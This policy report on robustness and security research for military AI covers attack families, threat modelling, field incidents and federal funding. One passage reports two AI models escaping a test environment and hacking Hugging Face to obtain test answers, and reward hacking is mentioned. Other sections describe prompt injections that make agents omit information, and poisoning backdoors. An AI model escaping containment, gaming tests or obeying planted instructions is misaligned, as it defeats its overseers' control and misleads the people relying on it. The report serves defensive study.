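# Robustness and security research for military AI: the case for federal funding, and how to limit the worst a failure can do

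## What the government was advised to do about fragile military AI

Robustness and security research is the study of how AI systems fail, whether in unfamiliar settings or under enemy attack, and how engineers can keep them working. It matters to armed forces because they use machine learning (software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) to find vehicles in aerial images, sort intelligence reports and fly aircraft without a pilot. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national defense, advised the US government to spend more research money on robustness and security, have experts from several fields assess the risks, and build systems so that a failure does limited harm.

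The advice was needed because a learned system's test score may not show how well it will work in the field. Consider a hypothetical armed drone that searches for enemy vehicles using an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category such as "tank" or "civilian truck". Its developers train the classifier on labeled pictures, test it on other pictures from the same collection and get a high score. That score measures average performance in conditions like those in the collection. If every picture shows dry ground in daylight, the score gives almost no information about how the classifier will handle snow, smoke or a tractor towing a load of pipes, and it will still assign a category to each of them. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called AI systems "brittle"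 at the edges of their competence and added that those edges are hard to locate in advance.

An enemy can search for the conditions that make an AI system fail. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 picture in 100 on ordinary flights. An operator should expect about ten mistakes in 1,000 pictures, scattered more or less at random. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint pattern causes the mistake will paint every truck with it, and the error rate on those trucks will climb toward 100 percent while the test score stays the same.

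### Robustness, security and safety

Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or by an enemy's design. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires a robust system to keep potential harm to people small when it operates in an unexpected setting. Reliability is narrower and means performing without failure for a given time under given conditions.

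AI security means protecting an AI system's data, model, inputs and outputs against deliberate interference or theft. Safety concerns the harm a system can do. Under the international standard's definition that NIST uses, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Because a weapon is meant to endanger life, the "defined conditions" for the drone have to specify whom and what it may endanger, where and when. Safety then means that the drone does no harm outside those terms.

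A system can have one of these properties without the others. The drone's classifier might be robust to snow and smoke but insecure because anyone can copy its model from a server. A drone that flies home as soon as it gets an unclear image may be safe but almost useless.

Engineers also separate accidental failures from deliberate ones. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind much of the Commission's chapter, describes several accidental failures. These include failures caused by a shift between training conditions and conditions of use, and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. AI systems that work alone can also fail when they interact, including with systems that belong to allies or adversaries. Deliberate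 failures come from adversarial attacks, which are attempts to make an AI system err. Both kinds arise from the same features of machine learning. Models depend on their training data, developers build them with a mathematical procedure that an attacker can run for other ends, and outsiders can often query a model or obtain its internal parameters.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters most for testing. Developers can estimate the rate of accidents by sampling the conditions they expect, but they cannot estimate the rate of successful attacks this way because the attacker chooses the conditions.

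### Four families of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's official catalog of attacks, sorts them by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Four families of attack are relevant to military systems.

Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a finished model during use. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use optimization to find the smallest change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that makes the model $f$ return a chosen category $t$, which means minimizing $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ subject to $f(x+\delta)=t$. An attacker without a copy can submit pictures and work from the model's answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also find the change on a substitute model and use it against the target, since different models often make the same mistakes. On a battlefield, the attacker usually cannot edit the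 drone's camera feed and has to alter the object, for instance by putting panels on the roof of a missile launcher that lead the classifier to return "civilian truck". Researchers have done something similar to road signs, using black and white stickers that fooled classifiers under a range of physical conditions. Simpler methods can also work without any optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages was uncertain about. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the fraudsters had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

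Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or changes training examples. If the attacker only wants to ruin the model, its overall accuracy drops and the developers can see this in their ordinary test scores. A backdoor is harder to detect. The attacker adds a small visual mark to some of the training pictures, the model learns to associate the mark with a category, and it performs normally until the mark appears in use. If the drone's developers regularly retrained its classifier on pictures from recent flights, an enemy who knew this could paint one roof marking on hundreds of civilian trucks. The people labeling the pictures would correctly label the trucks as civilian, and the model might learn to treat the marking as a sign of a civilian vehicle. The enemy could then paint it on missile launchers. Attacks in which the attacker doesn't control the labels typically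 need more poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Google's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from material supplied by outsiders, which makes regular retraining on battlefield pictures a particular concern.

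An attacker can steal a model by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. The imitation need not be exact to be useful for practicing evasion. Researchers have also recovered simple models from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them. Attackers can also test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For a military model, the answer can itself be secret, since a positive result for a picture of an air base would reveal that someone had photographed the base. If a drone comes down in enemy territory and its hardware does not protect the model, the enemy may be able to take the model directly. According to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*, the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corp. and the Robotics Research Center at the US Military Academy are building a tool that deliberately steals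 models to find out which designs and training methods are most vulnerable.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A model receives both its orders and its reading material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An intelligence analyst might ask one to summarize 200 captured documents. If the enemy has planted a sentence in one of them telling the model to leave out a certain brigade, the summary may omit it, and an analyst who reads only the summary will not know. The possible damage grows with the model's permissions. Developers now connect language models to web browsers, internal databases and command lines, and with such access a planted sentence could make the model send out or delete files. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list the attack under loss of service, loss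 of integrity and loss of privacy.

Defenses exist against all of these attacks, but the best-studied ones have a discouraging record. One team got past 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and another broke 13 published defenses by designing an attack to fit each one. The approaches that have held up best have drawbacks. Adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures and train the model on them with the correct labels, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mathematical guarantees typically cover only some inputs and changes below a certain size. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs that strong. Anyone who fields a learned system therefore has to plan for attacks that succeed.

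### The Commission and its advice

Congress created the Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the 15 members were technologists, business executives, academic leaders and national security professionals, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, and they agreed on the text by consensus. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

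The commissioners were eager to field AI. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that America was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and called for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, as a "modest down payment". Some commissioners came from companies with a stake in such spending, among them Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Chapter 7 reflects the same outlook in its case for dependable AI, which is that leaders will not adopt systems that routinely fail, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. Readers may discount the commissioners' enthusiasm, but their admission of fragility is worth taking seriously because they so wanted the technology fielded.

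In the first of the chapter's five areas, robust and reliable AI, the Commission asked for more federal research spending on AI security and robustness. It wanted the same spending to improve interpretability, meaning people's ability to understand why a system produced a given output, so that users could judge whether the system was working as intended.

It then advised agencies to consult groups of experts from different disciplines, who would assess risks and improve documentation. It suggested a label stating the narrow mission for which developers had designed and tested a system. With a label on the drone reading "dry terrain, daylight, military vehicles only", a commander in a snowbound valley would at least know that the test score did not apply there.

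The Commission's last piece of advice was to design the architecture, the arrangement of the whole system around its AI components, to limit the consequences of failure. The system should monitor how each component is performing and handle errors when something looks abnormal. On the drone, a monitor might detect that the classifier had reported forty tanks in a small village and switch off the weapon until an operator had looked. The Commission warned that a monitor is itself a new opening for spying and tampering and needs protection too. AI components should also be "self-protecting", meaning they validate the data coming in, and "self-checking", meaning they validate the data they pass on. The drone would reject a position reading that put it 300 kilometers from where it was a second earlier, and it would discard target coordinates outside its search area. The Commission also asked for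 "aggressive stress testing", in which engineers push the system until it breaks.

Some of these features protect better against an enemy than others. A check on incoming data catches data that look wrong, but a skilled attacker can make an altered picture look right, as the 10 defeated detection methods show. The check on target coordinates works even if the attack goes unnoticed, because it rejects any target outside the search area. It does not help if the classifier mistakes a school bus inside the area for a target.

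### Justified confidence

The chapter's title phrase comes from an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines "assurance" as grounds for justified confidence. An operator can feel confident after a few good flights, but justifying that confidence takes evidence that someone else can examine. The standard also requires stronger evidence as the stakes rise and people depend more on a system. The same test results might therefore justify an analyst's confidence in a classifier for sorting photographs but fall far short for releasing a weapon.

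NSCAI left the people in charge to decide how much confidence in the machine is enough in the given circumstances, and did not set a threshold. The Army's advisers took up the phrase "justified confidence" in September 2022, when the National Academies' Board on Army Research and Development held a workshop on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records that workshop.

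### The agencies

Carrying out the advice falls largely to a handful of federal bodies:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, that is, the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the civilian agency that pays for much of the basic research at US universities.
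- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests commercial AI models with their developers' cooperation and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, promotes and coordinates the military's use of AI, and in 2022 it absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center of the Commission's day.

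The White House returned to the research part of the advice in its July 2025 AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which called for a DARPA-led program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control of AI systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF announced that program in June 2026 as AI Forge. It will support university research on national security problems that private industry has underexplored, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026).

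## Finding out whether an attack is a real threat to a given system

Research money achieves more once engineers have worked out which attacks an enemy could carry out against a particular system. They do this with a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. A useful threat model also records how often the attacker can try and any easier ways it has to get the same result.

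### Writing the threat model

Assessing a threat starts with what the attacker wants. An enemy facing the armed search drone might want to hide its missile launchers, make the drone waste its weapons on wooden decoys, cause a scandal by getting it to hit a bus, or just bring it down. Each aim needs its own threat model, because a trick that serves one can spoil another. A garish roof pattern may keep the image recognizer from reporting a launcher, but anyone watching the video will notice it.

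The next step is to record what the attacker knows. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the Pentagon, measured how much this matters on a small image classifier that got 73 percent of ordinary pictures right. An attacker with the model itself cut that to 8 percent. An attacker who had neither the model nor its training pictures, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, but the classifier was useless either way. They cautioned that results will vary from model to model and urged the Pentagon to repeat the measurement on its own systems. For the drone, it is prudent to assume the attacker has full knowledge from the day the enemy recovers one with its model intact.

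The next step is to list what the attacker can tamper with. The enemy can paint its own trucks, put things on the ground beside them, and jam radio and satellite navigation. If developers retrain on recent flights, it can also affect the training images. It may be able to break into a contractor's network, but it normally can't alter the camera feed. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an intruder who could alter the feed could do far worse than retouch images. Systems that contain language models give an attacker more to tamper with. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, list 31 classes of weakness in AI that generates text or images, which is useful for checking whether a threat model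 has missed one.

An attack that rarely works can still be a threat if the enemy can try it many times. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. If an attack works once in 200 tries on average, an enemy who can make 200 tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The enemy's tries against the drone are slow and expensive. It paints a truck, sends it out, and learns only whether the truck came back. If the truck survives, the paint may have worked, or the drone may have been somewhere else that day. Someone attacking a program that reads incoming documents can try again with every document, at almost no cost.

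The last question is whether the attacker has an easier method. Hartnett and colleagues propose a strict test: a scenario is contrived if another method is simpler or works better. A printed pattern may keep a self-driving car from recognizing a stop sign, but so would a plastic sheet over the sign. Against the drone, the enemy can use a tarpaulin, a barn, a jammer or a plywood decoy launcher. This question eliminates more attacks than any other, but its answer changes with time. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia and Ukraine both want AI-guided drones partly because such drones could get around jamming. Where they do, jamming is no longer the easier method, and the recognizer becomes a more attractive target.

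### Patches and paint seen from the air

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) optimized patterns against a vehicle detector, with full access to it, and digitally added them to aerial pictures. A pattern on each roof cut the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, from 56 percent to 6 percent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent, so about seven-tenths of the drop came from covering the roof with anything at all. Optimization made more difference to the detector's confidence that a vehicle was there, which fell by 73 percent with the optimized pattern and 29 percent with the random one.

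Patches that work in digital images can fail once printed. The RAND researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep in the California desert and had a drone film it from as high as 400 feet (about 120 meters). The patches had cut detection almost to zero when pasted digitally into test pictures. Zhang and colleagues saw some effect on the real Jeep from about 100 feet, where the recognizer split it into two objects, and none from higher up. Hartnett and colleagues, five of the same seven researchers, apparently described the same filming but did not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended, probably because they applied a stricter standard. They attributed the failure to scale, since resizing a picture to 89.5 percent of its original size was enough to cancel a digital attack.

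Height matters because a patch covers fewer pixels from farther away. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ covers $fL/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) models a camera with $f$ of about 711, close to that of a common commercial drone. With that camera, a patch 1.2 meters wide, the size of the largest on the Jeep, covers about 21 pixels from 40 meters up and 7 from 120 meters. Seven pixels can't show much of a pattern, so roof patches are a weak threat if the search drone flies at 120 meters with such a camera. They become a stronger threat if it descends to 40 meters to confirm a target.

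The RAND test put the attacker at disadvantages that a determined enemy could overcome. Only one of the patches was trained to handle changes of scale, and the team had modest computing power. Woo and Lee report more worrying results, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. Paper patches of roughly the same size, filmed from about 40 and 60 meters, reduced a detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. At the lower end of that range, the detector would miss many vehicles.

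Shrestha and colleagues tested how much of an attack's effect remains when the attacker must use a sticker that can be printed and fits on a flat piece of roof. In simulation, their optimized sticker made four vehicle detectors miss at most 2.6 more vehicles in 100 than a plain sticker of the same size did. Results varied widely among models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel. One missed about 60 more vehicles in 100, and another missed fewer than two more. A drone's threat model therefore needs results for the vision model that drone uses, since results for other models are a poor guide.

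They then photographed printed stickers on toy cars and got no successes, but were careful not to call this a negative result. When $n$ independent tries all fail, the true success rate could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95 percent confidence. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of 26 percent, and ruling out even a 1 percent rate takes about 300 failures. Their own test could only put the rate below 13.3 percent, so it did not rule out the 12.1 percent that the simulation had predicted. Anyone told that an attack failed in testing should ask how many times the testers tried it.

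*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on small drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. These drones judge distance by the size of the box their software draws around the person. A patterned umbrella made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer, close enough to crash or be caught in a net. The attack worked every time when the researchers had full access to the tracking model, and it also worked on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. This is the best evidence that a physical attack can work outside the laboratory, but the drones were following people from within about 20 meters, much closer than a search drone would come.

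Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published stop-sign and speed-sign attacks on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed completely and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

They traced much of the gap to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, so an attacker hiding a sign has to fool the car at every look, while an attacker faking one needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car takes ten independent looks. A hiding attack that works on each look with 90 percent probability succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. A fake that works on each look with only 10 percent probability succeeds overall with probability $1-0.9^{10}$,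 or 65 percent. If the search drone remembers every detection, it becomes harder to hide launchers from it but easier to trick it into reporting a target that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left deception for later work, but a false target is the more dangerous error for people on the ground.

### Poisoned documents and hidden instructions

Poisoning a very large language model can take much less bad data than engineers could assume until recently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the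 models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

So a defender can't count on a large amount of clean data to dilute the poison. But the poison in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, a crude and harmless effect that the researchers chose because it is easy to measure during training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly wore the effect away. The drone's recognizer learns from pictures, so the figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to it. It is still more useful to ask how many examples an enemy can slip in than what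 share of the total they would be. If the developers train the recognizer once, on pictures they took themselves, that number is close to zero.

Hidden instructions in documents are easier to study because attackers need only text. A 2025 contest called ART tested them against AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as sending email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest that added agents that write code or operate a computer. It also required attackers to hide what they had done from the user. In one scenario, a planted message made an assistant mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of its summary. Over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model,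 Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real enemy would have to find out. But an attacker with several turns might do better, and successes kept rising steadily with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. The models date from 2025, so the percentages will not hold for current ones. However, more capable models were not reliably more resistant, so a newer model is not a safeguard by itself. By the formula above, 200 independent tries would give a 63 percent chance of success even at the best model's rate. An enemy who knows that analysts feed captured documents to an agent could easily make that many tries.

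### What enemies have actually done

Skeptics accept most of these experiments but doubt that they matter. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE. Many were academic demonstrations without malice, and others would not have achieved the attacker's goals or would have run into ordinary security measures. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that, for an attacker who can get into the network, ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on its model. On intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence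 that a real intruder had ever evaded detection with a mathematical attack on the model.

Their case is strong when the attacker already has access to the network, but weaker when the attacker has none, like an enemy watching the drone from the ground. The lack of recorded attacks is also weaker evidence in war, because an army that found a blind spot in its enemy's targeting software would be unlikely to publish it.

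Much of the evidence on record from Ukraine favors simpler methods, which require no knowledge of machine learning. An Associated Press analysis of Ukrainian military briefings, in ABC News' *Operation False Target*, found that fewer than 6 percent of Russia's long-range drones hit a discernible target over the months it covered. Most crashed, were shot down by air defenses or lost their way because of electronic jamming. Russia also mixed cheap decoys into the swarms to exhaust those defenses.

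In late May 2026, Russian trucks began to appear with zebra stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified heavy Ural and KAMAZ models among them. A Russian military blogger described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026). Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that striped trucks do not resemble the pictures the drones' recognizer learned from. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until the other side retrained on pictures of striped trucks and the painters changed the pattern. A truck with black and white swirls had already turned up.

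A cruder version of this happened earlier, in 2023, when Russian crews laid tires on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer vision models had trouble recognizing a plane with tires on it.

Neither case comes with a measured effect. The reports do not compare losses among striped and plain trucks, and Ukrainian officials insist that a human authorizes every strike, which would make the stripes less effective because people see through them easily. The skeptics seem to be right that enemies don't bother with optimized patterns, but enemies can still attack the recognizer with simple painted stripes. Woo and Lee's random patch, which did most of the damage to average precision, also suggests that an attack can work without an optimized pattern. Painting stripes costs so little that an army can repaint its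 trucks every month.

How long an attack works depends on how quickly the defender notices it. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors placed on vehicles to confuse a model that recognizes objects in radar images. The model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, then returned to 56 percent once they had retrained it on images that included reflectors. The RAND report therefore recommends support teams that can quickly detect and respond to such attacks, as well as more robust models. Testing systems before an enemy attacks them would also help. DARPA's SABER program is meant to do this by building a red team, a group that attacks battlefield AI systems to find their weaknesses.

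### Failures that need no enemy

Military drones also fail without anyone attacking them. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the defense company Anduril. More than a dozen boats rejected their instructions and automatically went idle. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the failure that November. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post openly hostile to the company, relays further details from the newspaper. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them in through the night until nine in the morning. Four sailors added warnings to the Navy's follow-up report, which also said that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

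The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Anduril replied in a blog post, putting the failures in the context of development work. The reply has some merit, since tests exist to find faults and a list of failures means little without the number of trials. But it does not address the sailors' complaint, which was about what the company had told the Navy.

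Other firms have had accidents. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes tests of boats from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies in which software faults led to a collision and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An Anduril Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground during an Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiraled down soon after.

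Few of these accidents resemble the errors studied in research on attacks. The idle boats had trouble with instructions, not images, and the public accounts give no sign that a learned model was to blame. This is a reason for the threat model to cover the whole drone, including its radio links, autopilot and operators, and not just the recognizer. Accidents are also easier to notice than attacks, because dozens of people see a boat adrift in a crowded exercise, while no one sees a drone fail to detect a launcher.

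### Which threat to rank first

A failure that has already happened by accident in a similar system belongs at or near the top of the list of threats. It will recur without any effort by the enemy, and an enemy who notices it can cause it on purpose.

Among deliberate attacks, cost per try is the best single guide to the threat. An attack ranks higher if the enemy can repeat it cheaply and see whether it worked. It also ranks higher if one discovery would defeat every drone in the fleet, as it would when they all carry the same model, or if operators would not notice the attack. When a drone is jammed, its crew sees the link drop and knows something is wrong, but when a recognizer overlooks striped trucks, the crew sees only an apparently empty road. An attack ranks lower if the only evidence for it comes from pictures edited on a computer, or from a camera much closer than the system's own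 will be.

For the search drone, flying at 120 meters, these signs give roughly the following order.

| Threat | Why it stands here | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar surroundings, software faults | Accidents recur in tests with no enemy present | Long trials in snow, smoke and towns without such failures |
| Jamming | Cheap, and effective on a large scale in Ukraine | A drone that can navigate and search without radio or satellite signals |
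| Plain paint, covers and decoys | Armies already use them, at the price of a can of paint | Quick retraining, or a person who checks every target |
| Hacking of the ground station or supplier | Harder to do, but gives the enemy far more than a fooled recognizer | Evidence of a break-in moves it to the top |
| Poisoned training pictures | Proven on language models, with no known battlefield case | Retraining on battlefield pictures moves it up sharply |
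| Optimized patches | Strong on a computer, weak from 120 meters | Lower flight, or the loss of a drone with its model intact |

The order would be different for another system. For an agent that reads captured documents and can send messages, camouflage experts would not be needed, and hidden instructions would come first, because the enemy writes the documents and can plant as many as it likes.

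## Deciding whether the federal government should pay

Some of the threats listed for the search drone need no new science. The contractor can fix a software fault at its own expense, and the armed forces can buy better radios to get around jamming. But nobody has a defense that reliably stops optimized patterns, poisoned training pictures or instructions hidden in documents, so the government can't get one by requiring it in a contract. The case for federal research money is mostly about threats of this kind.

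Advocates of federal funding argue that military systems need a kind of robustness that ordinary customers don't pay for. They expect companies to do too little of the research, because a company that developed this robustness would keep only a small part of the benefit. The government, in their view, can pay for the work, give the results to every contractor, and let researchers study secret threats. Any of these claims could be false, and if one is weak, the argument supports a smaller program.

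### Failures that no customer complains about

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the case for federal funding to the White House in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). It accepted that private capital drives AI research, and put American firms' investment at $109.1 billion in 2024. But it expected commercial incentives to leave some kinds of research underfunded, and wanted federal agencies to fund high-risk projects on robustness, reliability and interpretability for national security.

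A parcel company and an air force might both want a program that finds trucks in overhead pictures, but only the air force has to deal with opponents who disguise their trucks to fool it. When the parcel company's program fails, a customer complains, and an engineer can look up the picture that caused the trouble. When a military drone misses a hidden launcher, no one reports the error. Kraprayoon (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as a rude chatbot or a car that crashes. They are less likely to develop defenses against attacks by foreign governments, because those defenses may take years of research and have no clear buyer at the end.

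Military failures can also be far deadlier than commercial ones. CNAS (2026), in a later paper on AI that pursues the wrong goals, describes a 1991 timing error in a Patriot missile battery that let through an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Such incidents drove decades of investment in testing, which also shows that the armed forces will pay to make their own weapons reliable without a national research program. However, engineers could correct the Patriot's clock once they had found the error, while they have no general fix for pictures that fool an image recognizer, even when they can find them.

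For language models, military and commercial needs are more alike. A bank's software agent reads email from strangers, and a military analyst's agent reads captured documents, so instructions hidden in that text threaten both. Banks will pay for protection, so federal money adds more when spent on problems that only militaries have, such as enemies using paint to fool aerial image recognition or taking a model from a crashed drone.

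### Who keeps the benefit

Suppose a new way of training recognizers would cost $20 million to develop and would save the whole drone industry and its customers $100 million. The company that develops it makes a tenth of the drones, and its rivals soon copy the idea, so it gains $10 million. It will not do the research, although the benefit is five times the cost. In general, if research costs $C$, brings a total benefit $B$ and leaves its inventor a share $s$ of that benefit, a company will skip worthwhile work whenever

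$$sB < C < B.$$

When a company pays for research, economists call the benefits that go to everyone else spillovers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, uses spillovers to explain why even companies that invest heavily in AI invest less than would be best for society. It gives interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as examples of research with little short-term return to any one company.

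Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the science of dependable AI a collective good in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. It blames slow progress on the difficulty of the research and on competition, which pushes companies to build stronger models first. Its main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, two of the company's models broke out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers.

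The incident is good evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that companies spend too little, because OpenAI might have spent a great deal and failed anyway. Neither ARI nor Kraprayoon estimates what companies already spend on robustness, so the size of the shortfall is a guess.

The Pentagon is often the only American customer for an armed drone, so it could also require robustness in the contract and pay a higher price for it instead of giving the contractor a research grant. That works for protections engineers already know how to build, such as a check on target coordinates. But bidders could not honestly promise target-recognition software that an enemy can't fool with paint, and a company that found a way to build it would have no reason to share the method with the company that builds the next drone.

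### Sharing results and keeping secrets

Federal research does more good than a contractor's own only if other people can use the results. The government's AI testing center, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), no longer publishes its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began to ask why. The center has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit industry, while others think that closer ties to the president might bring the center more money.

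Some results should stay secret. CNAS lists access to classified material, neutrality and continuity among the government's advantages in developing tests and standards. A university laboratory can't study how the drone's recognizer handles a new foreign launcher if the only pictures of the launcher come from a spy satellite. But few people can read classified research, which removes much of the spillover that justified public money.

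An executive order of June 2, 2026 shows the trade-off in keeping security tests secret. It provides for a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can't detect. But academic researchers, smaller companies and many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure won't know the threshold or how the agency set it. Some developers of the tested models may not know either, if they lack clearance.

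For the drone, researchers can publish a better way to train recognizers, since an enemy gains little from reading about it, but the launcher pictures and the list of paint patterns that still fool the fielded model should stay classified. Kraprayoon proposes a compromise for research done with companies, in which they would contribute computing time and access to their models to a consortium led by DARPA and NSF. The companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, and the government could use the results for any government purpose. This would get a method into every military system, though a small company outside the consortium might have to wait for it.

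### What the government spends now

The Commission wanted much more federal money for AI research of every kind. According to CSIS, it advised the government to double non-defense spending every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was about $3.3 billion, a fifth of that year's target and less than the $4 billion the schedule implies for 2023. CSIS concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking.

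Only a small part of this money goes to robustness. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists estimated the share at NSF's computing directorate, the foundation's main funder of AI research. For each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, its analysts drew 100 grants at random from the results of a keyword search, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by purpose. Robustness and safety received about 6 percent of the AI money, with no clear trend. Interpretability received about 2 percent.

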